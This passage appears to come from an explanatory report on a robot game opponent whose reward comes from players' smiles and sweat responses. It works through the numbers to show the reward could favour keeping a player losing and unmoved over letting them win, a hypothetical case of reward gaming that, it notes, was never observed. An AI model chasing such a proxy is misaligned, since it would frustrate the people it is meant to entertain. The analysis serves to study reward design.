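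Under this formula, a smile without sweat adds nothing to the reward, so calm enjoyment does not count. A player who is losing and shows no sweat response earns the robot 0.33. One who is winning, smiling and has three sweat responses earns it 0.30, and more sweating would never take that above 0.33. A robot that followed this reward closely might therefore favour keeping a player losing and unmoved over letting them win and enjoy it. Nobody has seen whether this would happen, because the researchers trained and tested the software only on recordings of five people, made while the robot chose its facial expressions and changes of difficulty at random.
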